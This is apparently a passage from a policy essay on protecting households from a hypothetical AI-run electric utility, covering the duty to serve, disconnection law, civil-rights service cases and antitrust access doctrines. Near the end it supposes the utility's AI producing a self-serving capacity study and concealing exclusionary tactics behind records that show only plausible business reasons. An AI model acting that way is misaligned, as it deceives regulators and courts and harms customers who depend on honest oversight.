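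A government could protect food supplies much like the reserved dam, by barring owners from turning farmland into data centers or solar farms. Landowners would bear the cost, since they could no longer sell to the highest bidder. But this would protect only the land, so farmers could still sell their crops for biofuel if that paid better than food.

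## The duty to serve

A price limit helps only the customers a supplier agrees to serve. If the example district's utility could choose its customers, it could disconnect the households and sell all its power to data centers. The duty to serve forbids this. A utility may not pick only those customers it is "convenient or currently profitable to serve", in the words of a Michigan commission employee quoted in Energy Central's *Is “obligation to serve” an obstacle to fair electric markets?*

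### From inns to gas mains

English common law let most traders turn customers away. The exceptions, known as common callings, included innkeepers, carriers and farriers (who shod horses). Anyone in these trades had to serve all comers (Public Discourse, 2022). Bruce Wyman's *Cases on Public Service Companies* (1920) still described private callings as the rule and public callings as the exception. Grocers are in a private calling, so they have no general duty to serve.

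*The Innkeeper's Tale* (1996) traces the innkeeper's duty to fear of crime. The law made innkeepers pay for what their guests lost, and the public's right to a room grew out of that liability. The paper rejects the more obvious explanation, which is monopoly, since a traveler at nightfall might find only one inn. If this history is correct, the duty never depended on monopoly, and a legislature that extended it to competing grocers could cite the innkeeper's duty as precedent.

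Courts did not extend the duty to utilities automatically. In the New Jersey case *Paterson Gas Light Co. v. Brady* (1858), the plaintiff's lawyers argued that the public's interest in gas was great enough to put a gas company in the same position as an innkeeper, and that the court should set a precedent if none existed. The court refused because the company's charter allowed it to make and sell gas but did not require it to, which left the company free to serve the public only as far as it found profitable. Where courts took this view, the legislature had to create the duty by statute or write it into the company's charter.

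### What a utility owes its customers

The modern duty to serve begins with connecting customers. Tennessee's highest court held in 1913 that a utility must serve all the inhabitants of its city alike, "without discrimination, and without denial, except for good and sufficient cause", as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). The duty normally stops at the edge of the utility's service area, and an applicant far from existing lines may have to pay for part of the extension.

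A utility must also charge similar customers the same rates. It can charge a data center and a house different rates if they cost different amounts to serve, but it can't charge one house more than its neighbor because the neighbor has solar panels. This rule would stop an AI-run supplier from using meter data to charge each family the most it would pay.

Service has to be adequate as well as available, since a household gains little from a power line that fails every evening. England and Wales regulate part of this requirement through the *Water Supply and Sewerage Services (Customer Service Standards) Regulations 2008* (2008).

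A billing mistake did much to shape the rules on disconnection. In October 1972 Willie and Mary Craft moved into a Memphis house that had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electric meters. The city's utility began sending them two bills a month and cut off their service five times for nonpayment. Mary Craft repeatedly missed work to visit its offices, but nobody there gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her who could correct the bills. The state commission could not help because Tennessee law exempted city-owned utilities from its control.

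The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Crafts, six to three. State law allowed a cutoff only for good cause, so customers had a property interest in their service, which the Fourteenth Amendment protected. The utility therefore had to explain how to dispute a bill and offer a meeting with an employee with the power to correct it before cutting anyone off. The Court considered the risk of error substantial "given the necessary reliance on computers", and cited a finding that 16% of the complaints New York's commission investigated had ended in an adjustment for the customer. A meeting would be a small burden, because at least thirty days passed between a bill and a cutoff. The dissenters thought customers could pay and claim a refund, but the majority replied that many people can't afford to.

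*Memphis Light* protects only the customers of government-owned utilities, because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts governments. Customers of a privately owned AI-run supplier would need the same protection from state law or commission rules. Those rules should also specify who hears billing complaints. An AI could give every customer a prompt and patient hearing, but if it relied on the same records as the billing system, it might confirm that system's mistakes. Notice is still disputed even at public utilities. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund has been suing Cleveland since 2019 over its water shutoffs, liens and billing notices.

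In England and Wales, a water company can't disconnect a home for unpaid bills. The *Explanatory Notes, Water Industry Act 1999* (1999) list other protected premises, including schools, hospitals, prisons and fire stations. The Act also bans trickle valves, which reduce the flow to pressure people into paying. A power company with remotely controlled meters could do much the same by limiting a house to enough electricity for a few lamps, so a ban on cutting off power would need a similar provision.

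The cost of such a ban falls mostly on other customers. If 3% of the example district's households never paid, the utility would lose $840,000 a year, and recovering that from all sales would add about $8 to each household's bill. The loss would grow if more people stopped paying because they no longer feared a cutoff.

### When a supplier fails

A duty to serve does little to protect customers if the company that owes it collapses. Ofgem's *How you're protected when energy firms collapse* explains that Britain's energy regulator can then direct another firm to take on the failed company's customers. Their supply continues without a break, and households keep any credit in their accounts. When Tomato Energy failed in November 2025, British Gas became the supplier of last resort for its customers, who could leave without an exit fee (Ofgem, 2025). The process also handled the wave of failures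 that began in 2021, when 3.2 million people needed a new supplier, according to Current±.

In *The Common Law "Duty to Serve" and Protection of Consumers*, the legal scholar Jim Rossi asked who would pay for service obligations once companies had to compete for customers. When an energy supplier fails in Britain, the supplier that takes over its customers can claim its extra costs through a levy, and consumers have ended up paying much of it. Under a rule that Ofgem (2025) confirmed in August 2025, the failed company owes that money instead, but this helps consumers only if the company has assets left.

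This system works because a British energy retailer mainly buys power and sends out bills. When it fails, another company still runs the wires. The example district's utility owns the only wires, so a replacement would have to take over the network. Britain's fallback, special administration, is closer to what the district would need, but an administrator has to find someone who can operate the equipment. If the only competent operator were the failed owner's AI, the administrator would have to accept the owner's terms. The commission could prepare by making the utility deposit working copies of its network model and control software with a third party and rehearse a handover every year.

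### Leaving at a loss

A utility usually needs the commission's permission to stop serving an area, but the commission can't refuse forever if the service loses money. The Brooks-Scanlon Company, a lumber business, owned a narrow-gauge railroad in Louisiana that carried its logs and a little public traffic. When the company had cut all its timber, the trains stopped with the state commission's consent. The commission later ordered Brooks-Scanlon to run them again, which the company said would lose more than $1,500 a month. Louisiana's highest court upheld the order because it held that the company's ability to bear the loss should be judged by its business as a whole.

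The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Brooks-Scanlon Company v. Railroad Commission of Louisiana* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the state could not make the company spend its sawmill profits on a railroad for people "who do not care to pay for it". The Court later held in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Eastern Texas Co.* that a railroad certain to lose money could also tear up its line and sell the materials.

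States have some power to require unprofitable service from a company that stays in business. In *Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Company v. North Carolina Corporation Commission* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to order a railroad to run a particular train even though it would run at some loss. Holmes likewise accepted that a railroad may have to meet an unprofitable obligation in its charter if it keeps using the charter.

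The difference would matter if the example district's human population shrank. Suppose $12 million of the utility's yearly costs pay for local wires that only houses use, and its other costs come to 12.8 cents per kWh. If households alone paid for the wires, each of the 20,000 would owe $600 a year for them and $1,880 in total. Now suppose people move away until 4,400 households are left, and data centers buy the power the others used. Each remaining household would owe about $2,700 for the wires and $4,000 in total, which is what it would cost to bypass the utility. Families who could afford panels and batteries would then leave the network, raising bills for the rest until no household rate could cover the cost of the wires.

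At that point the utility could cite *Brooks-Scanlon* and ask to stop serving the houses. The commission could instead spread the $12 million over all sales, including those to the data centers. This would add 1.2 cents per kWh, return the household bill to $1,400 and still give the utility a fair return on its whole electricity business.

A court might not accept that answer, because Holmes also wrote that a state could not force a carrier to run "even a branch of business at a loss". The utility would argue that supplying houses is such a branch. The state would have a stronger case if the utility's franchise (its legal permission to operate in the area) had always made serving the houses a condition of serving the data centers. The commission should also stop the owner from moving the local wires into a separate company, because that company could show a judge that its entire business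 runs at a loss.

If the data centers left too, nobody would remain to share the cost. The state would then have to subsidize the wires, buy them or help the last households install their own power. The commission might be able to get no more than a few years' notice from the utility.

### Shaw and Coal Run

Black residents of Shaw, Mississippi, went without adequate service for decades because they had little influence over the officials who controlled it. The town had about 1,500 black and 1,000 white residents, but the state kept most black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Black families occupied nearly 98% of the homes on unpaved streets. All the town's modern street lights were in white neighborhoods. Sewers served 99% of white residents and only about 80% of black residents. Every home had water, but most of the white area had six-inch mains, while most of the 74 homes in one black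 neighborhood depended on pipes two inches wide or less.

Black residents sued, and the case went to trial in March 1969, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The trial judge accepted the town's explanation that it had paved and lit its busiest streets first. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed in *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw, Mississippi* (1971). The engineer who recommended which streets to pave had never surveyed their traffic, and the town had called streets in black areas too narrow to pave while paving streets of the same width in white areas. The court did not require proof that officials meant to discriminate. It ordered the town to submit its own plan for equal services, with the white side of town as the standard.

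The full appeals court upheld that ruling in March 1972, three years after the trial. Judge Charles Clark dissented in *Andrew Hawkins v. Town of Shaw, Mississippi*, calling litigation an "inefficient and insufficient remedy" for inequalities found in thousands of towns. The residents had asked for better services rather than damages, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights later reported improvements to Shaw's paving, sewers, lights and water mains.

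Coal Run is a neighborhood of about 25 homes just outside Zanesville, Ohio, most of them owned or rented by black families. Mining had contaminated its groundwater, so residents hauled water, collected rain and melted snow. In 1956 a new water main reached the homes of nearby white families but stopped short of Coal Run. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio set out both sides' accounts in *Kennedy v. City of Zanesville, Ohio* (2007). Residents testified that they had been asking for water since 1954. The city sent one resident to the regional water authority, which told him it was the city's problem, and the city told another that it was the county's. One woman said she overheard a water official use a racial slur while saying that the residents would never have running water.

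The city replied that a private association had decided who could connect to the line, and the county said it had never received a petition from Coal Run. They also pointed out that nearly 28% of the county's homes had no public water. But a map comparing water connections with the race of residents became key evidence for the plaintiffs, according to GovLab's *Open Data's Impact*.

Residents complained to the Ohio Civil Rights Commission in July 2002. The governor's office called the local governments together the next month. Water arrived in early 2004, nearly fifty years after the first requests. In July 2008 a federal jury awarded the 67 residents almost $10.9 million, as Time reported. Individual awards ranged from $15,000 to $300,000, depending on how long each person had lived there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Black Ohio neighborhood unjustly denied water for decades,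 jury finds*. The city and county paid in March 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kennedy v. City of Zanesville*.

The award was far larger than the cost of supplying the water. In 2000 the city's water superintendent estimated that a main would cost less than $450,000, though a later study put the cost at $1.9 million. But a penalty that comes after fifty years does little to influence the officials who make the early decisions, most of whom will have retired by then.

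The ordinary duty to serve did not help Coal Run, because Ohio law allowed cities to extend pipes beyond their limits but did not require it. The residents won under civil rights law by showing that public bodies had treated them worse than their white neighbors. The Fifth Circuit had applied the same reasoning in 1974 to a Florida city that refused water to a housing project for minority farmworkers. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Farmworkers of Fla. Hous. Project, Inc. v. Delray Beach* (1974), a city may have no duty to serve outsiders, but once it serves some, it can't discriminate by race among the rest.

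Both communities also depended on outsiders with power over the local government. Federal judges did not need votes from Shaw's white residents, and the Ohio Civil Rights Commission did not answer to the county. If AIs controlled both the supplier and the local government, human customers would need a similarly independent enforcer.

### Neglect without intent

An AI-run supplier could let service to humans decay without planning to, by following a rule that never mentions them. Suppose the example district's utility ranks repairs by the sales they restore. A street of 50 houses uses about 57 kWh an hour, while a 30-megawatt data center uses 30,000. If both lose power, the crew goes to the data center first. If the utility also uses this ranking to decide which old equipment to replace, the wires serving the houses will get steadily worse.

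Shaw defended its sewers with a similar rule. The town said its policy of putting sewers into every new subdivision, black or white, helped explain why it had not reached the older unserved streets. The Fifth Circuit replied that past discrimination had left those streets without sewers, and that the policy would "freeze in" the gap.

That argument is weaker in constitutional cases today. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court listed *Hawkins* among decisions it disagreed with to the extent that they did not require proof of a discriminatory purpose. Someone challenging an AI's repair schedule might find no such purpose, or no record that would reveal one. The constitutional rule in these cases also concerns race, so it wouldn't cover unequal service to houses and data centers.

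Utility law is more promising because a commission can require adequate service without proving why service got worse. The commission would still need a standard for adequate service. The reliability of household service before AI took over the utility would be a better standard than the reliability of service to data centers, because later neglect could not lower it. Data centers are a poor comparison because they take power at high voltage from a few well-protected lines. If the average household went from two hours without power a year to five, the commission could order a repair plan with deadlines, much as the court did in Shaw.

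### Equal terms for digital customers

The duty to treat applicants equally protects households when they are the less profitable customers. Even if a data-center company offers more for the power, the utility must still connect a new house on the standard terms.

The data centers can use the same rule. According to Energy Central, their developers are asking utilities for connections of a gigawatt or more. A one-gigawatt connection would draw almost nine times the example district's average load. If the utility had to accept every application in the order it arrived, families moving into new homes might have to wait behind a data center.

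Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that people have used the word "non-discriminatory" to argue for charging similar rates to customers who impose different costs. A commission can charge large customers for the costs they cause, as AEP Ohio's tariff does, and so solve that problem without favoring humans.

A preference for humans as such is harder to reconcile with equal treatment. Lifeline rates and household priority in a shortage would both favor humans over digital customers that cost the same to serve. The Memphis utility made a similar argument against the Crafts, claiming that continuing service during a billing dispute would discriminate against customers who had paid. The Supreme Court was not persuaded, because customers who pay late still pay. But a data center that lost power so that houses could keep it would have a stronger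 complaint of discrimination.

A legislature could settle the matter by writing the preference into law, and need is probably the most defensible basis for it. The English ban on water disconnections is based on need, protecting a building because people live, study or receive medical care there. The *Water Industry Act 1999* defines a dwelling as a house, caravan, boat or similar structure, so a data center would probably not qualify even if a digital mind ran inside it.

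A law based on need might not always favor humans, however. A power cut could kill someone on a home ventilator, while a digital mind would lose only time if operators could store it and restart it unharmed. But a digital mind that could not survive an interruption would have a serious claim under such a law, much like the patient's.

Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee that anyone gets service. *Washington v. Davis* recounts that Jackson, Mississippi, closed five public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate its facilities. The Supreme Court had allowed the closures, partly because the city treated both races identically. A utility that stopped supplying power at household voltage would likewise treat all applicants alike, but only households would lose their supply.

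Households therefore need a guaranteed minimum that doesn't depend on what other customers receive. The commission could require the utility to keep every house connected and reserve 3,000 kWh a year for it, even in a shortage. For all 20,000 households, this would take 60 GWh a year, or 6% of the power the district uses now. The utility could sell the rest on equal terms.

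## Essential facilities and access to a rival's network

Price limits and the duty to serve control how a single seller treats its customers. Essential-facilities law can require the owner of a network to let a rival use it, which could give those customers a second seller.

Suppose 2,000 of the example district's households form a cooperative and build a solar farm. With batteries and some backup power from other generators, the cooperative can supply its members' 20 GWh a year for 8 cents per kWh. The utility's network costs average 4 cents per kWh. If members paid that amount to use the network, their power would cost 12 cents per kWh instead of 14, and each household would save $200 a year. But the AI-run utility owns the only wires between the farm and their homes, and it earns more when they buy its power.

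### From the St. Louis bridges to the telephone network

American antitrust law usually lets a company, even a monopolist, choose its trading partners. The main exception grew out of a railroad case, *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). The financier Jay Gould and several railroads had formed an association that bought up the facilities for taking trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis. *Saving Otter Tail* (Coker 2005) reports that other railroads could use them only if every member agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this arrangement violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The Court let the association survive on the condition that other railroads could join it or use its facilities on nearly equal terms.

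*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) is the precedent closest to the cooperative's situation. Otter Tail supplied electricity to most of the towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. Several towns wanted to run their own power systems and buy cheap electricity from federal projects, but they needed Otter Tail's lines to carry it. The company refused to carry it or to sell the towns power at wholesale. The Court found that no engineering problem prevented Otter Tail from doing so and that it had refused "solely to prevent municipal power systems from eroding its monopolistic position". The refusal violated section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids firms from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals.

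Neither decision laid down a general rule about essential facilities. Appeals courts did that from the late 1970s. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, considered AT&T's refusal to connect MCI's long-distance service to its local telephone networks. The court required a plaintiff to prove four elements:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
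2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

MCI proved all four, but the court ordered a new trial on damages because MCI had not separated the losses caused by AT&T's unlawful conduct from those caused by lawful competition. The second jury awarded far less than the first.

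### The case against forced sharing

In 1989 the legal scholar Phillip Areeda, coauthor of the leading antitrust treatise, called "essential facilities" an epithet in need of limiting principles. He thought courts should order sharing only in exceptional cases, when it was likely to lower prices or increase output or innovation. Sharing that only split the monopoly profit with another firm would not qualify. He also thought courts should not impose a duty to deal that they could not supervise. Herbert Hovenkamp, who continued the treatise, has called the doctrine "troublesome, incoherent and unmanageable", as Coker notes.

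Forced sharing can also discourage investment. A company may decide not to build a network that rivals could use as soon as it succeeded, and rivals may not build their own if a court will give them access to someone else's. Partly for this reason, the Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* concluded in 2008 that refusals to deal with rivals should play no meaningful part in enforcing section 2. The report also quoted a question Stephen Breyer had asked as an appeals judge: how could a court determine a fair price without acting like a rate-setting agency? The department withdrew the report in 2009.

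Defenders of the doctrine reply that courts can sometimes base the price of access on an existing one, such as what the owner charges other customers. The law professors Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller add that open infrastructure benefits many people in ways its owner can't charge for and therefore ignores.

For the example district's wires, the objection about investment is weak. Customers have been repaying investors for the wires through depreciation charges, plus a return, and the cooperative would pay its share of both. The difficulty of setting a price is a more serious objection, but the commission has already calculated the network's costs. Sharing is therefore most practical where a regulator can set the charge, but since 2004 those have also been the cases plaintiffs are most likely to lose.

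### How *Trinko* and *linkLine* narrowed the claim

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to share their networks with rivals. The law office of Curtis Trinko, which bought its local service from AT&T, alleged that Verizon had delayed or ignored rivals' orders in New York to discourage people from becoming the rivals' customers. The Supreme Court ruled for Verizon in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

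The Court contrasted Verizon with the company in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. That company had sold a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, but it ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival any tickets, even at full retail price. Because it gave up profitable sales, a jury could infer that it expected to gain from the rival's decline. Verizon had never chosen to share its network. The 1996 Act had forced it to do so at rates based on cost, so its reluctance to help rivals was weak evidence that it meant to harm competition.

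The Court thought the statutory duty to share weakened Trinko's case, though Trinko's lawyers had thought the duty helped. The Court said it had never recognized the essential-facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it now. It held that such claims should fail where an agency "has effective power to compel sharing and to regulate its scope and terms".

In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a related claim. Internet providers that leased lines from a telephone company complained of a price squeeze, in which the company charged them so much at wholesale, and its own retail customers so little, that they couldn't compete. The Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals has no duty to supply them at a price that leaves them a profit. Its low retail prices are also lawful unless they are predatory, meaning that they are below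 cost and the company is likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. Combining lawful wholesale and retail prices does not create a separate antitrust violation.

The example district's utility could use a squeeze like this against the cooperative. The utility's own power costs 10 cents per kWh before network costs, 25% more than the cooperative's 8. If the utility raised the charge for using its wires to 7 cents and kept its retail price at 14, the cooperative would have to charge 15. The cooperative would lose its members despite its cheaper power, while the utility still covered all its costs. Under *linkLine*, the cooperative would have no antitrust claim unless the utility already had an antitrust duty to carry its power. The commission could prevent the squeeze by holding the charge at 4 cents.

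### Duke Energy's offer to Fayetteville

A dispute in the Carolinas tested these limits. Duke Energy held more than 90% of the region's wholesale power market and owned both power plants and transmission lines. In 2014 NTE, a Florida company, began building a gas-fired plant at Kings Mountain, North Carolina, and eventually took nine customers from Duke. Judge Niemeyer (2024) described NTE's evidence in *Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC v. NTE Carolinas II, LLC*, his opinion for the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. In internal documents, Duke estimated that its costs were 25% to 30% above NTE's and called NTE its "biggest threat".

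Long contracts protected Duke from most of this competition. Its wholesale customers typically signed for twenty years and had to give several years' notice before leaving. The exception was the city of Fayetteville, which brought in about $100 million a year in net revenue and could leave in 2024. NTE planned a second plant, at Reidsville, that needed a customer of about that size and access to Duke's lines. Federal rules required Duke to provide that access, and in 2017 it agreed to connect the plant if NTE paid about $59 million for the work.

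In February 2019, Duke told NTE to wait for invoices before making its scheduled payments. Duke sent none, so NTE did not pay. In May, NTE used its contractual right to suspend the work. Duke declared a breach and demanded payment of invoices it later admitted it had never sent. One Duke official wrote "breach! breach! punt em!" In September, Duke ended the agreement and listed the Reidsville project as canceled in the public queue for grid connections, where lenders and customers could see it.

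Meanwhile Duke offered Fayetteville benefits worth $325 million. About $42 million was a discount that no rival could match, because it applied to power the city was already bound to buy from Duke before mid-2024. The other $283 million came from Duke paying about four times as much as before for electricity from the city's inefficient power plant. In return, Fayetteville would pay more for power from 2024 than NTE would have charged. The city signed in November 2019 without inviting other bids.

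Duke expected to lose $100 million on the deal. In its best-case scenario, it would recover the loss by raising rates for other wholesale and retail customers, many of whom had no alternative. Households in the example district would face the same risk if the utility gave a data center a discount to stay and the commission let the utility collect the difference from everyone else.

The trial judge dismissed NTE's antitrust claims in 2022. He considered Duke's acts one at a time, found each lawful, and reasoned that "0 + 0 = 0". On August 5, 2024, the Fourth Circuit sent the case back for trial. Judge Niemeyer held that a court must consider acts together when they form part of one scheme and do not fit the established tests. He concluded that a jury could find that Duke had excluded a more efficient rival by means other than efficiency. The canceled connection also resembled *Aspen Skiing*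 in that Duke gave up a profitable agreement, although federal rules had forced Duke into it.

The full Fourth Circuit voted eleven to two against rehearing *Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC v. NTE Carolinas II, LLC*. In a dissent published with the order, Judge Quattlebaum objected that the ruling combined two failed claims, which *linkLine* forbids. He thought Fayetteville had simply taken the offer that saved it the most money. That fairly describes the city's choice, but it leaves out the customers who were to pay for the offer.

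Duke asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* advised the Court not to in December 2025. The department argued that *linkLine* rejected one theory about prices but did not stop courts from examining how a monopolist's acts work together. Duke Energy's *Supplemental Brief* (2025) replied that the government and plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to "roll back decades" of the Court's efforts to give antitrust law a clear structure.

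The Supreme Court refused to review the ruling on January 12, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Review Duke Energy Antitrust Suit* (2026). On March 6, three days before the trial date, the companies settled on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Duke Energy Settles Carolinas Power-Monopolization Lawsuit* (2026). A loss at trial could reportedly have cost Duke more than $500 million, including the tripling of damages under antitrust law.

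That figure comes from Ostoyich, Morello and Pankey (2026), in *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions*. The three Clifford Chance lawyers warn that plaintiffs can now combine lawful acts into an expensive claim and press companies to settle. The Supreme Court's refusal to review the case sets no precedent, though the lawyers read it as a tacit endorsement. The Fourth Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in only five states, and no jury decided whether NTE's account was true.

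### When an agency has the power but does not use it

The trial judge had also relied on the "effective power" passage in *Trinko*. The judge concluded that NTE could not bring a refusal-to-deal claim because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, requires utilities to share their lines. Niemeyer treated regulation as only one factor and looked at what it had achieved. In May 2020 FERC confirmed that Duke needed the commission's approval to end the agreement over NTE's objection, but by then Fayetteville had been under contract to Duke for six months.

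In that case the agency was willing to act but did so too late. A rival would be worse off if the agency could order access but never did, perhaps because it had come to serve the utility's interests. If a court counts that unused power as "effective", it won't order access either, because the agency could. Suing the agency seldom helps, since American courts rarely order an agency to enforce the law against someone else.

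*Trinko* itself supports a narrower reading. The Court noted that regulators had already acted on Verizon's failures, and that Verizon had paid $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to rivals as a result. In *Otter Tail*, a federal agency could order connections and had done so for one town, yet the utility still lost.

A state can shield private companies from antitrust claims by regulating them instead. But in *FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the state must actually supervise the companies, and it denied protection to insurers whose rates state officials could have reviewed but had barely checked. A court could similarly read "effective power" in *Trinko* to require a regulator that actually uses its power.

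However, an agency may be right to turn a rival away, for instance because the line is full. If every refusal gave the rival a second hearing in court, judges would have to decide engineering questions that the agency understands better. They would also have to set the charge for access without the agency's help, which Areeda thought courts could not do. A sensible compromise would be for courts to defer to an agency that heard the complaint and gave its reasons while the rival could still compete, but not to one that ignored the complaint. The Supreme Court has not adopted such a rule.

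Coker would allow claims like *Otter Tail* only against conduct that evades regulation. This rule would cover a utility that leaves part of a deal out of its filings, as Duke did when it sent FERC its new contract to supply Fayetteville but not its agreement to buy the city's power. It is less clear that the rule would cover a utility whose regulator knows all the facts but doesn't act.

### Access under European law

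European Union law also starts from the principle that companies may keep their assets to themselves. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company has to share such an asset only if the asset is indispensable to the rival, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that rival, and the owner has no objective justification for refusing. The delivery network was not indispensable, because newspapers could also reach readers through the post, shops and kiosks.

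The Court limited that test in its *Android Auto* ruling of February 2025. Google had kept an app off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The app, made by a branch of the Italian power company Enel, let drivers find and book electric-car chargers. The Court held that Enel did not have to prove Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built it for other companies' apps as well as its own.

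On September 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) set out how the Commission will apply these rulings. The strict test from *Bronner* covers an asset that a dominant company developed solely for its own use. The asset is indispensable only if a rival needs it to enter or remain in the market, cannot realistically duplicate it and cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. If an alternative exists, even a less advantageous one, the asset is normally not indispensable.

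Most other limits on access come under a looser test. The Commission asks whether the conduct departs from normal competition and can exclude rivals. It does not require the asset to be indispensable. Unfair terms, slow replies and delayed negotiations can all meet this test.

The looser test also applies when legislation, regulation or a contract already limits the owner's control over access. The Commission bases this on a December 2025 judgment involving Lukoil's Bulgarian companies. EU electricity law requires network operators to carry other suppliers' power, so a company shut out of a European grid would normally benefit from the looser test. A legal duty to share makes an antitrust claim easier to win in the EU but harder in the United States. If a European energy regulator failed to enforce the duty, the excluded company could still bring a competition claim. The Commission's guidelines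 do not bind the courts, which could take a stricter view.

### High prices where there is no rival

Access claims belong to companies that want to compete, so households gain only if such a company exists and then charges them less. A second AI-run supplier could win access to the district's wires and match the utility's price, and households would pay the same as before. The cooperative is a more promising rival because its owners are also its customers.

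American households themselves have little chance of winning an antitrust suit over high rates. Three justices in *Trinko* would have dismissed the case because the plaintiff was a customer of Verizon's rival rather than the rival itself. Under the filed-rate doctrine, customers generally can't collect antitrust damages over a rate that a regulator has approved. Niemeyer noted that most appeals courts don't apply this rule to competitors.

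A high price doesn't by itself violate American antitrust law. The Court in *Trinko* called charging monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system", because the prospect of doing so encourages companies to take risks and innovate. That reasoning applies better to a new drug than to wires a utility has owned for decades under a legal monopoly.

EU law does forbid some high prices. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists unfair prices among the abuses of a dominant position. In *United Brands* (1978), a case about Chiquita bananas, the Court of Justice described an excessive price as one that bears no reasonable relation to the economic value of the product. It set out a test with two steps:

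1. Is the difference between the price and the cost of production excessive?
2. If so, is the price unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products?

The Commission lost on this point because it had not worked out what the bananas cost to produce.

Suppose the example district were in the EU and its utility raised the price from 14 to 40 cents per kWh. The old price already included an ordinary profit, so the 26-cent increase would probably meet the first step. For the second step, there would be no competing product to compare. An authority could look at what utilities in other districts charged, though this would help less if AI-run utilities everywhere had raised their prices together.

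The utility might argue that its electricity is worth 40 cents because households would pay that much to replace it. If a court accepted replacement cost as the measure of economic value, the rule would give the least protection to the most captive consumers. The rule also would not help if scarcity had raised the utility's costs to 26 cents and it charged 26, because the price would pass at the first step.

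European authorities rarely bring excessive-pricing cases, because they are reluctant to calculate fair prices and often expect high prices to attract new sellers. Most recent cases concern old medicines without effective competitors. In 2021 the drug company Aspen promised the Commission it would cut the prices of six cancer medicines by about 73% on average. The 2026 guidelines cover only the exclusion of rivals, so they give authorities no new test for excessive prices.

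National competition law has sometimes gone further with utilities. In 2010 Germany's highest civil court largely upheld a competition authority's order that the water company in Wetzlar cut its prices by about 30%. The authority had compared the company's prices with those of similar water companies.

High prices are unlikely to attract new sellers to build a second network of local wires or water mains, so the usual reason for leaving high prices alone is weak there. The rule against excessive prices could therefore be a useful backup if a commission stopped doing its job. A working commission can set prices before customers pay them, but an authority normally uses this rule after customers have been overcharged, and proving a case can take years.

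### The cooperative's chances

An American court applying the *MCI* test would readily accept three of its elements. The utility controls the only wires, a second set would cost far too much for 2,000 households, and the utility refuses to carry the cooperative's power. The fourth element, feasibility, could be harder to prove. The solar farm would need a capacity of about 11 megawatts, which is modest in a district that draws 114 on average, but the nearest line might still be too small. The utility may have the only good model of the network, and its AI could quickly produce a detailed study showing no spare capacity. To check the result, the cooperative would need its own engineers and access to that model.

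*Trinko* would probably be a larger obstacle, because a court may dismiss the claim if the state commission has authority to order the utility to carry the cooperative's electricity, even if the commission does nothing. The cooperative couldn't turn to FERC instead, because federal law generally bars FERC from ordering a utility to deliver a rival's electricity to retail customers.

Many states also give one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity to homes in its area. In 2018 North Carolina's highest court upheld a decision against a nonprofit that had sold electricity to a church from solar panels on the church's roof. Under a law like that, the cooperative could not sell power to its members, even if the utility agreed to carry it, unless the legislature changed the law.

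If the state allows such sales and the commission sets the wires charge at 4 cents, members will save their $200 a year. The utility will collect $2 million less from the members but save only $1.2 million on fuel and purchased power. Spreading the $800,000 shortfall over all other sales would add about $8 a year to the bill of each of the other 18,000 households.

The cooperative would be worth much more if the utility's retail price rose to 40 cents. If the charge for the wires stayed at 4 cents, a member would pay $1,200 a year while a neighbor paid $4,000 for the same amount of power. But if the utility could set that charge freely, it could raise it to nearly 32 cents, and members would save almost nothing. A right to use the wires therefore protects the cooperative only if someone also limits that charge.

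The ruling against Duke might help if the utility signed an agreement to connect the farm and then engineered a breach. But NTE relied heavily on what Duke's employees had written to one another. An AI-run supplier could hold back the same invoices and offer members a temporary discount without leaving a message as damaging as "punt em". A court might learn more from the AI's records than from a manager's email if the records showed how the AI had reached each decision, but they might contain only a plausible business reason for every step.

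The cooperative would also have much less money at stake than NTE, which waited six and a half years from the canceled connection to the settlement. Being shut out would cost the members a total of $400,000 a year, which antitrust law would triple to $1.2 million in damages. A losing defendant has to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, but the members would need a lawyer willing to wait years for an uncertain payment. The utility could find it cheaper to delay than to comply, especially if it expected the farm's lenders to give up first.

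A European cooperative would start from a stronger position. EU law lets citizens form energy communities that share power among their members, and it requires network operators to cooperate with them. If the utility stalled, the cooperative could argue that the utility was obstructing access the law already required, without having to prove that the wires were indispensable. It could also ask the competition authority for a temporary order, which might keep the solar farm going until a final decision.

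## Regulatory capture

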